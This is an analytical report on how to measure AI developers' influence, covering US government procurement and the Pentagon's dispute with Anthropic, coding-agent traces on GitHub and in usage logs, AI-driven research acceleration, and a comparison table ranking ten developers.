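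Microsoft's Copilot appears in 102 of the uses and Claude in 25, mostly at the State Department and the Department of Health and Human Services. OpenAI probably reaches more of the listed uses than Anthropic does, because Copilot uses OpenAI's models. The four-to-one ratio is weak evidence, though, because the inventory is least reliable for this kind of product. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies consolidate their reporting of ordinary commercial software, on the grounds that listing every use would be impracticable. A department where 20,000 people draft letters in ChatGPT might therefore have fewer entries than a laboratory with three small experiments.

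Agencies also often leave out the supplier. *The vendor field, exactly as agencies reported it* found a supplier entry for only 115 of the 445 uses that agencies classed as high-impact, and some of those entries were phrases such as "Vendor proprietary". The inventory includes plans and pilots as well as working systems, and about 9% of the uses had already ended, according to FedScoop.

Five agencies (Health and Human Services, NASA, Veterans Affairs, Energy and Justice) reported 1,893 of the uses, or 52%. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) also finds that a handful of large agencies account for most federal AI use. The five may have reported more uses partly because they keep better lists.

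The table puts the federal records side by side. The inventory figures are for 2025 and the prices are from late November 2026.

| Developer | OneGov offer | FedRAMP | Pentagon agreement of July 2025 | Uses in the inventory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40% off tokens until January 2029 | High, plus Impact Levels 4 and 5 | up to $200 million, cancelled in March 2026 | 25 |
| OpenAI | 50% off tokens until December 2028 | offered in authorised environments | yes | unknown, including an unknown part of Copilot's 102 |
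| Google | $0.47 per agency until February 2027 | – | yes | – |
| xAI | $0.42 per agency until March 2027 | – | yes | – |
| Meta | earlier arrangement for Llama, not on the current list | – | – | – |

A dash means missing information, not a "no". GSA's rule requires Google and xAI, for example, to at least be seeking FedRAMP approval. The records show that four American developers can sell to federal agencies on easy terms, but the records aren't enough to rank them.

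### The Pentagon's ban on Claude

In 2026 the US government removed Anthropic, a leading developer, from many of its systems for reasons unrelated to Anthropic's benchmark scores. The dispute began in late 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

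Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the concerns understandable but said that no supplier would hold a veto over his department, and that other suppliers had never raised such objections.

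The Pentagon later added a security argument. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes a memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who pointed to Anthropic's ability to change Claude's guardrails and weights. He also wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a sensitive operation abroad. Michael said this made him doubt that the software would keep working when the military needed it. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding.

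On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Claude removed within 180 days. The Pentagon relied on two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, which disagreed.

On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set aside the designation under the first law, finding that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Hegseth had also threatened to use emergency powers to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that Claude endangered national security. The court accepted that the Pentagon could choose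 another supplier, but not that it could impose penalties this broad. Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The 2018 law behind it covers the risk that anyone might manipulate a product so that it stops performing its function, and the majority held that good intentions make no difference. Anthropic had said it had no remote "kill switch", but the judges replied that it shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covers deliberate subversion and not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms. She warned that the next supplier would face the same threat if it refused the Pentagon's demands.

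This second ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar it from defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse listed the case as ongoing in November (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

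### What the ban reveals about the measure

Adoption by governments depends on political acceptance as well as quality, and procurement records don't separate the two. The Pentagon had used Claude in connection with military operations since 2024, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). After the ban in February 2026, a measure of government adoption would have recorded a steep fall for Anthropic at the Pentagon, although Claude had not become worse. Hegseth himself had said three days before the ban that it had "exquisite capabilities".

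The ban came close to an experiment on how much Claude mattered, because the Pentagon removed the model and continued with others. Constantin (2026), in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, reported that 90% of the classified AI workload had left Anthropic by September, and Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, expected the rest to follow within weeks. Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, reported that Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said in October that replacing Claude had had no operational impact. If he is right, Claude was widely used at the Pentagon but added little beyond what its rivals could provide.

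I would be wary of that conclusion.

Sankar's company runs the platform and depends on the Pentagon's business, and outsiders cannot inspect classified work. According to 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, the Pentagon had planned to finish removing Claude by the end of August but was still using it after that because so many systems contained it, including Palantir's Maven Smart System for sorting and analysing intelligence. The Pentagon was able to replace Claude, but doing so took about seven months.

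The Pentagon is also only one part of the government. A month after the appeals ruling, GSA signed its new agreement with Anthropic. The company says that use by federal civilian agencies has grown about 20-fold in a year and that weekly users of Claude for Government have increased eightfold since February. These figures are the company's own and come without the underlying totals, but they are hard to reconcile with a government-wide halt. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) describes an administration divided over the company. A single figure for use by the US government would combine the Pentagon's ban with the growth Anthropic reports at civilian agencies, and so obscure both.

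The ban did not visibly damage Anthropic's sales either. In March the company told the appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, but its quarterly revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters. Losing a powerful customer can greatly change a developer's influence over military AI with little effect on its income.

### California and China

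State governments can make different choices from the federal government. In June 2026, while the Pentagon's designation under the 2018 law was in force, California gave all its state agencies access to Claude at half price (Constantin, 2026, *California gives all state agencies access to Claude at half price*). Like the OneGov agreements, this shows that officials may use Claude and at what price, but not how many of them do. Anthropic counts about 500 federal, state and local organisations as users, so most of the roughly 90,000 local governments in the United States are not included, although one large state department may matter more than a thousand small towns.

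A supplier's accounts give some idea of state demand in China. 张 lists government bodies, state-owned firms and banks among the customers for Z.ai's private deployments, the models it installs on customers' own machines. In 2025, for example, Z.ai worked with a city-owned investment group in Hangzhou on models for public transport, flood control, and road and bridge maintenance.

These deployments fell from 73.7% of Z.ai's revenue in 2025 to 13.5% in the first half of 2026, but that doesn't mean the state stopped using its models. Even if income from deployments had stayed level, their share would have fallen this much once total half-year revenue grew about 5.5-fold, and Z.ai's API sales were growing very fast. The company also deliberately cut back its deployment business.

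In any case, the category matches government demand only loosely, because it includes banks and leaves out state bodies that buy tokens through the API. A city office can also download Z.ai's published weights and run them without paying for the model, and that use would not appear in the accounts.

### Classified use and reliance

The largest gap in the American records is defence and intelligence. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies do not have to report their AI uses in the public inventory, and other agencies can leave out national security uses. For the same reason, GAO, Congress's audit office, had to omit the Pentagon from its review of agencies' inventories. The Pentagon has expanded its work with Google, OpenAI and xAI since the ban, but no public record shows how it divides its workload among them.

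Even the developer may not know how a government uses its AI. Anthropic has no direct view of how the Pentagon used Claude Gov, and it couldn't read the risk scores that the system recorded for each prompt. Its two restrictions existed only in the contract, and it had no technical means of enforcing them. A developer can therefore supply a government with much AI work without being able to count or control it.

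Reliance is just as hard to observe in civilian agencies. Veterans Affairs reported 215 of the 445 high-impact uses, including one that summarises clinical data. The inventory entry for that use would be the same whether doctors relied on the model very little, by reading the whole file and then checking it against the summary, or almost completely, by reading only the summary.

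## Code records and usage logs: how much work agents do

Agents usually leave more evidence of their work than other uses of AI do. When an agent changes a program, the change goes into a dated record, and the agent's developer can log the steps it took. These records come closer than contracts or subscriptions to showing how much work a developer's models do, but it isn't obvious what to count.

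### Units of agentic work

An agentic task is a piece of work that a person hands to an agent and that takes several steps to complete. Renaming a button and rebuilding a payment system each count as one task, although the second might take a good engineer a week. The line between agents and chatbots is also blurred. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of OpenAI's coding agent Codex based on the company's data, treats Codex as an agent and ChatGPT as a chatbot. But in one week of June 2026, 22% of ChatGPT's turns used an external tool and 40% of Codex's turns didn't. A turn is one instruction and everything the model does in response before it stops.

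| Unit | What it counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Turn or run | one instruction and the work that follows | a small edit counts as much as a week's project |
| Tool call | one action, such as opening a file or running a test | jobs with many small steps dominate the total |
| Token | text that the model reads and writes | rereading inflates the total |
| Agent-hour | time that an agent spends running | slower agents score higher |
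| Human-equivalent hour | time that a skilled person would have needed | someone has to estimate it |
| Accepted result | changes merged or products released | results differ in size, and perhaps nobody checked them |

The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* reports that Peter Steinberger, an engineer at OpenAI, ran about 100 copies of Codex at once on his open-source project. In one month, they made 7.6 million requests and used 603 billion tokens, at a cost of $1.3 million. They averaged about 79,000 tokens per request, and their total was six times Google's 100-billion-token threshold for its heaviest customers. These numbers don't measure how much the project improved.

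The unit a study counts sometimes depends on the data available. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its own coding agent. But it can't reliably group API requests from customers' own agents into sessions, so for those it sampled about a million individual tool calls. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering. This is software's share of actions, not jobs, because a job with 200 tool calls is 200 times as likely to appear in the sample as a job with one.

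Anthropic measured how long Claude Code ran in each turn before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes in January 2026, up from under 25 minutes three months earlier. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours. This estimate doesn't conflict with Anthropic's shorter times, because METR measures a task by how long a person would need to do it.

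Human-equivalent hours are the most natural unit for comparing developers because they put fast and slow models on the same scale. Johnston and colleagues had a model estimate how long an experienced person would need for each request in a small sample from personal accounts. The share of users who made at least one request worth eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026. Some of this increase could come from heavier use rather than harder tasks, because people who make more requests have more chances to make a large one. If one request in 100 is that large, someone who makes 10 requests a month has a 10% chance of making at least one large request, and someone who makes 30 has a 26% chance.

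Epoch AI tried a similar method on public code. It asked models to judge how long each accepted change to the Codex repository would have taken an engineer without AI. Among 41 core contributors, 8% of contributor-days in the second quarter of 2026 contained more than 24 hours of such work, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch calls this an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently. METR (2026) faced the same problem in a survey of 349 technical workers, so it asked how much more value they created instead of how much faster they worked. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart that would have taken days by hand, but that they would never have built otherwise. Counting those days as time saved would greatly exaggerate the benefit.

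### How researchers find agents on GitHub

Most public evidence about agents comes from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Each project has a repository, which holds its files and their history. A commit is a saved set of changes. A pull request is a proposal to add one or more commits to a project, and the project's maintainers merge it if they accept it.

Researchers look for several kinds of trace:

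- Some agents have their own accounts. Copilot's agent and Devin work this way, while Codex, Cursor and Claude Code open pull requests through the account of the programmer who launched them, according to *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026).
- A line at the end of a commit message can credit an agent as co-author. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) searched author and co-author fields for "claude", "cursor" and "copilot" and found 48,563 commits in 1,219 repositories.
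- A pull request can carry an agent's label or come from a branch (a separate line of work on the code) with a telltale name. Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index* uses branch names to help find Codex's pull requests.
- Projects often keep instructions for agents in files such as CLAUDE.md. These suggest that a project uses an agent but don't show how much work it does.

*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) combined methods for detecting coding agents across more than 180 million repositories. Its October 2025 data contained 850,157 commits by Claude Code. Searching for Anthropic's account alone would have found 28,154 of them, or 3.3%.

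The best-known collection of pull requests is AIDev, which covers 932,791 pull requests from five agents in 116,211 repositories (Li, Zhang and Hassan, *AIDev*, 2026). It relies on agents' accounts, platform labels and commit data, according to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026). The table compares the commits Khosravani and Mockus studied with pull requests from AIDev's first version, described in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025). A project's stars are a rough sign of its popularity.

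| Agent | Company | Commits, data to autumn 2025 | Pull requests, data to mid-2025 | Pull requests in projects with over 500 stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot's agent | GitHub (Microsoft) | 1,127,201 | 16,531 | 1,462 |
| Claude Code | Anthropic | 850,157 | 1,509 | 101 |
| Devin | Cognition | 215,998 | 24,893 | 2,729 |
| Jules | Google | 209,911 | – | – |
| Codex | OpenAI | 843 | 411,621 | 2,686 |
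| Cursor | Cursor | – | 1,981 | 144 |

### How labels can reverse a ranking

Claude Code has about 1,000 times as many commits as Codex in this table, but Codex has about 270 times as many pull requests as Claude Code. This is mainly because the two tools leave different traces. Claude Code adds a co-author line to its commits by default, as *Agentic Much?* (2026) notes, whereas Codex is most visible when its cloud service opens a pull request. The periods also differ by a few months, but that can't explain such a reversal.

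The number of commits labeled with an agent's name can depend far more on the agent's default setting than on how much people use it. Suppose two agents each write 1,000 commits. The first adds its name unless users object, and 5% do, so researchers find 950. The second adds its name only if users ask, and 1% do, so researchers find 10. Projects can also forbid these labels, according to *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), and labels can disappear when maintainers combine several commits into one.

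The results also depend on which projects are counted. Codex opened 90% of all the pull requests in AIDev's first version, but Devin opened slightly more than Codex in projects with more than 500 stars. Many of Codex's pull requests were evidently in small or personal projects, where a change may affect only one person.

The names credited in commits also don't always identify the model's developer. Cursor, for example, has used Moonshot's Kimi, and a commit that credits Claude can come from another company's tool. In Amplifying's sample of 92 commits that credited the agent Cline, 13 also credited Claude or Copilot, so adding up the totals for each agent would count those 13 twice.

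Acceptance rates don't solve the problem of low-quality work, because they depend on who does the accepting. Of the 33,596 pull requests in AIDev from projects with more than 100 stars, only 24% received a formal review, and 40% received a review or comment from an account other than the author's. The second figure isn't comparable between agents, because Devin opens pull requests from its own account, while Codex opens them from the account of the programmer using it. That programmer's comments therefore count toward the figure for Devin but not for Codex. On a personal project, the person who launched the agent is often the only one who could reject its work.

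Amplifying does have merge rates for CodeRabbit, a tool that reviews code and can also change it. Between May and October 2026, maintainers merged 65% of the 1,672 pull requests that CodeRabbit opened after someone asked for a change in conversation. They also merged 57 of 81 pull requests in which it fixed work credited to other agents. Counting such repairs can overstate useful work, because if one agent introduces a fault and another removes it, both merged changes are counted even though the program is no better than before.

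### The newest public counts

These records are probably better for estimating the share of projects with traces of agents than for producing a ranking. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) estimated that share at 15% to 19% of GitHub projects in October 2025, and Anthropic says the share has more than doubled since late 2025. In open-source AI research projects, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found traces of AI-written code in 17% of pull requests by the end of its study.

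More recent totals for individual agents are less reliable. Khosravani and Mockus counted 886,122 Claude Code commits in data from April 2026, only 36,000 more than the total six months earlier. Such a small increase is hard to believe because Anthropic's run-rate revenue grew about fivefold between the end of 2025 and late May, so the April data probably miss most of the new commits. Claude Code ranks first and Jules second in the same count, but it seems to leave out Copilot's agent, which already had more commits than either in October.

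Amplifying updates its index more often and warns that its larger estimates can vary by 30% to 40% between runs. It treats every count as a minimum.

All of these counts miss private code, which is most of what companies write. Anthropic reports in its S-1 that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, and almost none of that work would appear in a count of public code. The counts also understate some developers more than others. A developer that sells mainly to banks will look smaller than one that is popular with hobbyists, even if their agents do the same amount of work.

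### The developers' own logs

AI developers' usage logs cover private work. In OpenAI's logs, the number of people who used Codex each week rose more than fivefold between January and June 2026, according to Johnston and colleagues. Codex's share of the output tokens from Codex and ChatGPT combined was 16.5% for personal accounts, 63.3% for business accounts and 99.8% for OpenAI staff.

Fewer than 1% of the active personal users had used Codex in the previous four weeks. If their Codex use produced 16.5% of the tokens, the average Codex user generated at least 20 times as many tokens with Codex as the average user did with ChatGPT. User counts therefore greatly understate how much work agents do.

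Few outsiders yet use agents as heavily as OpenAI's employees do. About two-thirds of external Codex users never ran two agents at the same time during the week studied. At OpenAI, 29% of users ran five or more at once. The median employee had agents running for 2.5 hours on 11 June, while employees at the 99th percentile averaged about 71 agent-hours a day, equivalent to about three agents running nonstop.

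Anthropic's figures for Claude Code use different units. Users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, but nobody can calculate the total hours without a current number of users, which Amplifying notes is missing from the S-1. The filing does show that use is uneven. In the third quarter, the top 5% of Claude Code users on enterprise plans spent about 20 times as much as the average enterprise user who didn't use Claude Code.

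The logs also show roughly how much people still contribute. At Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Outside the company, new users let Claude act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for experienced users. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each action to watching for mistakes, so it would be wrong to credit the agent with all the work in sessions without step-by-step approval.

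The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots to Codex* points out that every number in the Codex study comes from the company that sells Codex. The Claude Code figures likewise come from Anthropic, which sells Claude Code. Each company chooses which figures to release, and the two sets overlap too little to show whose agents do more work.

### More code and more releases

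*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 programmers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests per programmer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise. Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold because the company also had more programmers. By the end, AI wrote about 90% of them.

This is good evidence that the company could absorb much more code without an obvious fall in quality. But management had told people to increase pull requests, and programmers can raise the count by splitting one change into two. The share of pull requests with at least one human review also fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three reviews a month, but the number they approved without comment doubled. Some faults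 are found only when someone inspects the code, so a steady reversal rate is weaker evidence of quality when people inspect a smaller share of it.

*Comprehension Audits* found that in public projects, people reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI, and typically eight percentage points fewer of those with traces. The gap disappeared when every contributor was weighted equally, so it came from a few prolific contributors. Among people who ran fleets of agents, fewer than 30% of pull requests received human review.

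In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured finished software as well as code. They combined the public activity of more than 100,000 GitHub programmers with records of their AI use, and compared programmers who adopted AI tools with similar ones who hadn't. Tools that complete lines of code raised the number of commits by 40%. The cumulative increase reached 140% with interactive agents and 180% with agents that work on their own. MIT Sloan reports that the number of projects rose by only 50% and releases by only 30%.

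The explanation that Demirer and colleagues favour is that people have become the bottleneck. Someone still has to decide what to build, test it and take responsibility for releasing it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A standard production formula with this elasticity and equal weights shows how strong the effect is:

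output = (½ × AI effort^−3 + ½ × human effort^−3)^(−1/3)

If human and AI effort both start at 1, output is also 1. Raising AI effort to 2.8, an increase of 180%, raises output to only 1.24. Even unlimited AI effort would raise output to at most 1.26 unless people also did more. The equal weights are only an illustration, but the 24% gain is close to the measured 30%.

In four large app marketplaces, the researchers found a moderate increase in new apps and no increase in total use. Extra apps that nobody opens add little to an AI developer's effect on the world. But counting releases can also understate the benefit, because agents repair old programs and build tools that a company never sells. Most of the data also predate the models of late 2026, which need less help. The results are still a strong reason not to treat a doubling of commits as a doubling of useful work.

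### Agents inside the developers

Some of the heaviest users of agents are the companies that build them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the median member of the company's research organisation used more than $600 of agent tokens a day at API prices, and the member at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Over 21 working days, $600 a day comes to $12,600 a month, more than the $10,200 per employee at the median firm in the top 1% of Ramp's customers, although Ramp's figure is what firms paid and covers all their staff.

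Epoch AI found that this spending had recently been doubling about once a month. Willison (2026) describes OpenAI's chart, in which the median rose from about $50 a day in April to $150 in June and roughly $600 in late August. Much of the increase came suddenly in late July, which he guesses was because staff had gained access to the model that later became GPT-6 Astra. If a new model costs more per token, spending can rise without any extra use.

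OpenAI also measures running time in agent-workdays of eight hours each. In mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June. This doesn't mean that agents did three times as much research as people, because a slow agent uses more agent-workdays than a fast one for the same job. Agents also needed at least one human intervention in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

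Anthropic has used the amount of code its contributors merge as a measure. They merged eight times as much per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that coding agents alone must have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. That is a large assumption, since agents can easily write long code, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion.

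Higher output per researcher also doesn't necessarily mean faster progress. The number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August, but the researchers also had much more compute. If researchers can prepare ten experiments a day but have enough chips to run only five, faster coding won't help much until they get more chips.

### Whether AI is speeding up research

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to measure progress more directly. Its staff spent 11 weeks on the work, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on models, compute and staffing. They compared how fast scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose before and after October 2025.

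METR estimates that Anthropic's models recently improved 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. Anthropic's ratio may be higher because its earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper.

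METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the pace is now 1.9 times the old one, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase (0.8 × 0.9), and without it the pace would be about 1.2 times the old one. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. But the 80% is a judgement based on interviews and internal evidence, and it is less certain than the acceleration. The scores also come mostly from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work could be slower.

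Google DeepMind said in October that its progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

The 88% figure is compatible with METR's result, since an engineer who spends ten minutes guiding a change that used to take a day is still involved but works much faster. The steady index is a real difference, because a constant rate of increase shows no acceleration. Both findings could still be correct, because they concern different companies, each with an index it built itself. Google's view may also be changing. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, in an interview published on 29 November,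 called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

The measurement has practical consequences for Anthropic, whose safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic" acceleration. As *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra thought that Anthropic had already crossed it. On 10 November Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, but because of what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had also concluded that Anthropic's models might plausibly have crossed an early warning threshold by July.

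### Unreleased models

A developer's most capable model may be available only to its own staff. Such a model earns no revenue, has no public benchmark score, and doesn't appear in customers' payment records, router logs or procurement contracts. If it helps the developer build a better model next year, market measures will show the benefit only after the new model goes on sale.

Estimates of computing capacity include this work because they count chips used for research, but they don't show which model is using the chips. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its most advanced model, the unreleased Astra, after early signs that it might have critical hacking abilities. The computing capacity used for training experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59% in the following week. Researchers used the freed chips for experiments on other models, which offset about 85% of the drop, so someone who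 could see only the total would hardly have noticed the restriction.

Outside assessors can see more if a developer gives them access. METR reviewed performance data for Anthropic's unreleased models, although it didn't have unrestricted access to the models themselves. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster.

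## How the measures rank developers when set side by side

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each come first on at least one measure. The table gives the main figures for ten developers, and a dash means there is no comparable figure. In the compute column, the number in brackets is the compute the parent company owns.

| Developer | ECI of best model | Compute used, million H100e (owned) | Announced tokens, trillion per 30 days | Run-rate revenue, $ billion | App users, million | US firms paying |
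|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Date* | 1 September 2026 | December 2025 | in each cell | in each cell | in each cell | October 2026 unless stated |
| *Type of source* | test results | reconstruction | company announcements | filing, press or estimate | companies, data firm | Ramp's payment records |
| OpenAI | 161.7 | 1.74 | over 648 (API, spring 2026) | 50 (press, November 2026) | over 800 weekly (October 2025) | 40.6% |
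| Anthropic | 162.5 | 1.19 | – | 81 (filing, October 2026) | – | 44.8% |
| Google | 157.1 | 1.58 (4.98) | 3,200 (all products, May 2026), 691 (API, April 2026) | – | over 650 monthly (October 2025) | 4.5% (January) |
| Meta | 155.2 | 1.00 (2.31) | – | – | – | – |
| SpaceXAI | 156.2 | 0.62 | – | 0.5–3.2 (estimate, February 2026) | – | 6.3% |
| ByteDance | – | – | over 1,500 (December 2025) | 4.0 (estimate, mid-2026) | 380 monthly (reported in 2026) | – |
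| Alibaba | 156.4 | – | – | 2.4 (estimate, mid-2026) | 170 monthly (reported in 2026) | – |
| DeepSeek | 155.2 | – | – | 0.5–1.0 (estimate, mid-2026) | 130 monthly (reported in 2026) | 0.3% (September) |
| Moonshot | 157.3 | – | – | 1.0 (estimate, mid-2026) | – | – |
| Z.ai | 152.0 | – | – | 1.6–1.8 (estimate, mid-2026) | – | – |

Twenty-five of the table's 60 cells are empty, and only OpenAI has a figure in every column. The table has no columns for government adoption or agents' work because no source counts them the same way for more than a few of these developers.

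Some of the filled cells are also uncertain. SpaceXAI's revenue, for example, ranges from about $500 million a year if only sales of Grok through the API are counted to about $3.2 billion if subscriptions to the social network X that include Grok are added. The range comes from *Ranking the AI Giants* (Rolfes, 2026), a report for investors by the data firm PitchBook.

Two rankings can disagree simply because the figures have different dates, cover different parts of a company or follow different accounting rules. It makes sense to correct for these differences before concluding that two developers have different kinds of power.

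### OpenAI and Anthropic at the same date

OpenAI and Anthropic are roughly level on the ECI. In the table, OpenAI has 46% more compute than Anthropic and 38% less revenue, but the compute figures are from December 2025 and the revenue figures are from autumn 2026. A lot changed in between, so the table doesn't show that OpenAI led in compute at the same time as Anthropic led in revenue.

At the end of 2025, OpenAI led Anthropic on almost every measure. You and Bye put the two companies' combined run rate at $30 billion, of which Anthropic had $9 billion, so OpenAI had about $21 billion. In October 2025, more than twice as many of Ramp's firms paid OpenAI as paid Anthropic. Epoch AI gave OpenAI's best model, GPT-5.2, an ECI of 152.0 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 an ECI of 149.9, although the intervals overlap. The main exception was API spending, where Menlo Ventures already had Anthropic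 ahead.

Anthropic then overtook OpenAI on revenue, probably in the spring of 2026. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI ended November at about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's expectations. No compute estimate exists for the same month, but Anthropic's faster growth in spending suggests the two are now too close to rank on compute. So most of the apparent conflict between the compute and revenue rankings comes from comparing different dates.

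Accounting rules are unlikely to explain Anthropic's lead in revenue. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) describes OpenAI's run rate as income from active subscriptions plus a yearly projection of recent usage, which sounds much like Anthropic's method. OpenAI declined to tell Fortune how it calculates the figure, so the details could differ. The treatment of cloud sales matters more, but even under OpenAI's old convention, about 48% of Anthropic's sales would have to be made through cloud providers to reduce its $81 billion to $50 billion.

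After these corrections, OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026 is still higher than Anthropic's, at about $50 billion against roughly $31 billion, even though OpenAI earns less, and investors cover the shortfall. Landymore reports that OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion last quarter, while Anthropic lost $567 million in the third quarter. According to Forlini, OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion of cash this year and has $130 billion on its balance sheet, which would last just under three years at that rate.

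OpenAI also has far more users than Anthropic, but few of them pay. If 5% of ChatGPT's roughly 900 million weekly users subscribe, it has 45 million subscribers. Anthropic had about 40 million small paying customers over a full year, so the two may not be very far apart in number. OpenAI's free users still give it an audience that Anthropic doesn't have, and OpenAI has started selling advertising aimed at them.

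### Google with and without its other businesses

Google has announced a token count almost five times OpenAI's and owns nearly three times as much compute as OpenAI uses. Both figures cover all of Google, whereas OpenAI does little besides AI. Google leads by about 7% on API tokens alone. Google DeepMind, the division that develops Gemini, used an estimated 1.58 million H100e at the end of 2025, slightly less than OpenAI.

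The narrower figures are better for judging how much work Google's models do for outside customers, and the broader ones for judging what Google could do if it moved chips to DeepMind from its other businesses. Google's lead in owned compute is therefore a source of power, but a different one from running more AI today.

Revenue can't be narrowed in the same way, because Google reports no separate figure for AI. Staff numbers are also hard to compare. For a company like Google, Epoch AI counts only employees of the main AI division, but for OpenAI it also counts support staff, whose counterparts at Google may work in other divisions.

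Google's rank on benchmarks has moved much more than its rank on chips, because one release can lift a developer several places on the ECI, while data centres take years to build. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the top score in Epoch AI's data for December 2025, at 154.0. By September 2026 Google was fourth, behind Moonshot. In October it returned to third after Gemini 4 Argon tied Anthropic's Fable 5.1, though Mantell and Stewart ranked Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra joint first. Throughout this period, Google remained one of the world's largest owners of AI chips.

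### Chinese developers' scores, sales and traffic

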